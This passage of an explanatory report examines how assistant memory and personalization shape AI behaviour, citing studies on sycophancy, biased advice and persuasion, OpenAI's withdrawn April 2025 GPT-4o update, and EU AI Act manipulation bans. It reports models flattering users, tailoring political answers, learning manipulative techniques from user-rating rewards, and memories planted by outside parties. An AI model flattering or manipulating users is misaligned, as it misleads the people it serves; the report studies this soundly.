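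| GPT 4.1 Mini | 16% more | 4% more |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change | 25% more |
| GPT 5.1 | No significant change | No significant change |

Companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, and the result for GPT 5.1 suggests that the effect is not inevitable. For some models, invented conversations raised agreement about as much as the user's own, so some of the increase did not come from knowing the user. Any long text before the question may make a model more agreeable.

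The study found that the profile played a clearer role in what it calls perspective sycophancy, where a model's answer reflects the user's values or political views. This increased only when the material let the model understand the user. A conservative and a socialist who ask about the same tax could then each get an explanation that suits them, without seeing the other's.

Some tailoring of this kind is harmless or useful. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) examines assistants that overdo it. In one of its examples, an assistant remembers that a user likes fast music and recommends fast tracks when the user needs something else. The paper found that such mistakes are widespread. An assistant that makes one is letting an old preference override a current request, though it isn't necessarily flattering the user.

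### Advice and news

Memory can also change advice without making the assistant more agreeable. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models tests of emotional understanding in which the right answer did not depend on the user. The models still interpreted the same situation differently for different user profiles, and several of the best were more accurate when the profile described someone from an advantaged group. If Owen asked why a friend had stopped talking to him, he might get a worse answer because the assistant remembered that his family was poor.

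The best evidence on how people respond to advice from an assistant with memory comes from Google DeepMind, part of a company that sells such an assistant. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about the user.

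Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalization did. But personalization did affect their attitudes to advice and what they shared about themselves, and the two kinds had different effects. This partly supports Kaneko and colleagues' finding, from simulated users, that memory changes what people disclose.

Five days is short compared with years of use. In a pilot, the researchers also noticed that the model made conversations more emotional, and before the main study they instructed it to stop. That was right for the participants, but a product without such an instruction might affect people more strongly.

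Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which access to past chats had no effect on people's social and emotional health but made them more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. Users may be less suspicious of recommendations from an AI they see as a friend, though the trial did not test this.

CJR noted in April 2026 that nobody had directly tested how personalization changes the news people see. The nearest evidence is the finding about perspective sycophancy. CJR also describes interviews with 20 people who preferred AI to going directly to news publishers, partly because they thought AI was less biased. People who believe this would have little reason to check whether an assistant had adjusted a story to suit them. Outside parties can also plant preferences in an assistant's memory, so a recommendation may serve a company the user has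 never dealt with.

### What has happened in real products

The clearest public case of a flattering product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, including by validating doubts and fuelling anger. It thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that limited sycophancy. Williams and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, but this model flattered users in general rather than a select few.

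OpenAI also said that memory had made the problem worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish the data behind either claim, so outsiders cannot check them.

The nearest real-world evidence on personalised persuasion comes from advertisements written by language models. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues paid to show such advertisements on Meta's platforms to women, men, young adults and older adults in the United Kingdom. The personalised versions did not get significantly more likes, comments or other reactions overall than the general ones. Among older adults, adapting the tone and language significantly reduced engagement.

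Meta's system still selected who within each group saw an advertisement, so this was not a true randomized experiment. The personalization was also crude, since knowing that someone is over 55 reveals little else about them. An assistant that has talked to someone for a year could personalize much better, but no public study has measured whether a commercial assistant's memory changes what its users buy or believe. The companies could find out by turning memory on or off for users at random and comparing the two groups. The assignment would have to be random because people who switch memory on themselves may already trust the assistant more.

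### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative techniques and certain ways of exploiting people's vulnerabilities. These bans apply in all settings, while the Act's ban on inferring emotions applies only at work and in education.

| What a regulator must show | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
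|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Use of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Influence | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by impairing the ability to make an informed decision | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
| Decision | The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | No separate requirement |
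| Harm | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

The late-night offer to Owen might meet the first two requirements of either ban, since he is sixteen and the company picked a moment when he was tired. But the price of a revision course is probably not significant harm. A chatbot that encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs would be much more likely to fall under the ban. Pearson's messages would almost certainly have been legal.

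A regulator does not have to prove that the company wanted to harm anyone. The European Commission's guidelines also say that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its maker intending it, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment. However, the Act's preamble says that ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation. Showing a mattress advertisement to someone who sleeps badly would therefore be hard to challenge under these rules, whether or not privacy law allows the memory to be used this way.

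Proving the effect on a particular person is harder. An experiment can show that one group of users changed their minds more than another, but not what any one of them would have decided without the assistant. Finding a suspicious technique in a chat doesn't prove it either. Shen and colleagues measured how far 1,035 people's beliefs moved after talking to a chatbot, which in some cases had a hidden aim. When they applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations, the results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed.

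A regulator would have a better case with the company's own records. Internal documents could show that the company wanted to sell to tired or lonely users, and logs could show which memories the assistant received before it made an offer. The regulator could also rerun the same conversations without those memories. If the offer disappeared, that would show that the profile had changed the assistant's behaviour, though the regulator would still have to connect that change to the person's decision and the harm.
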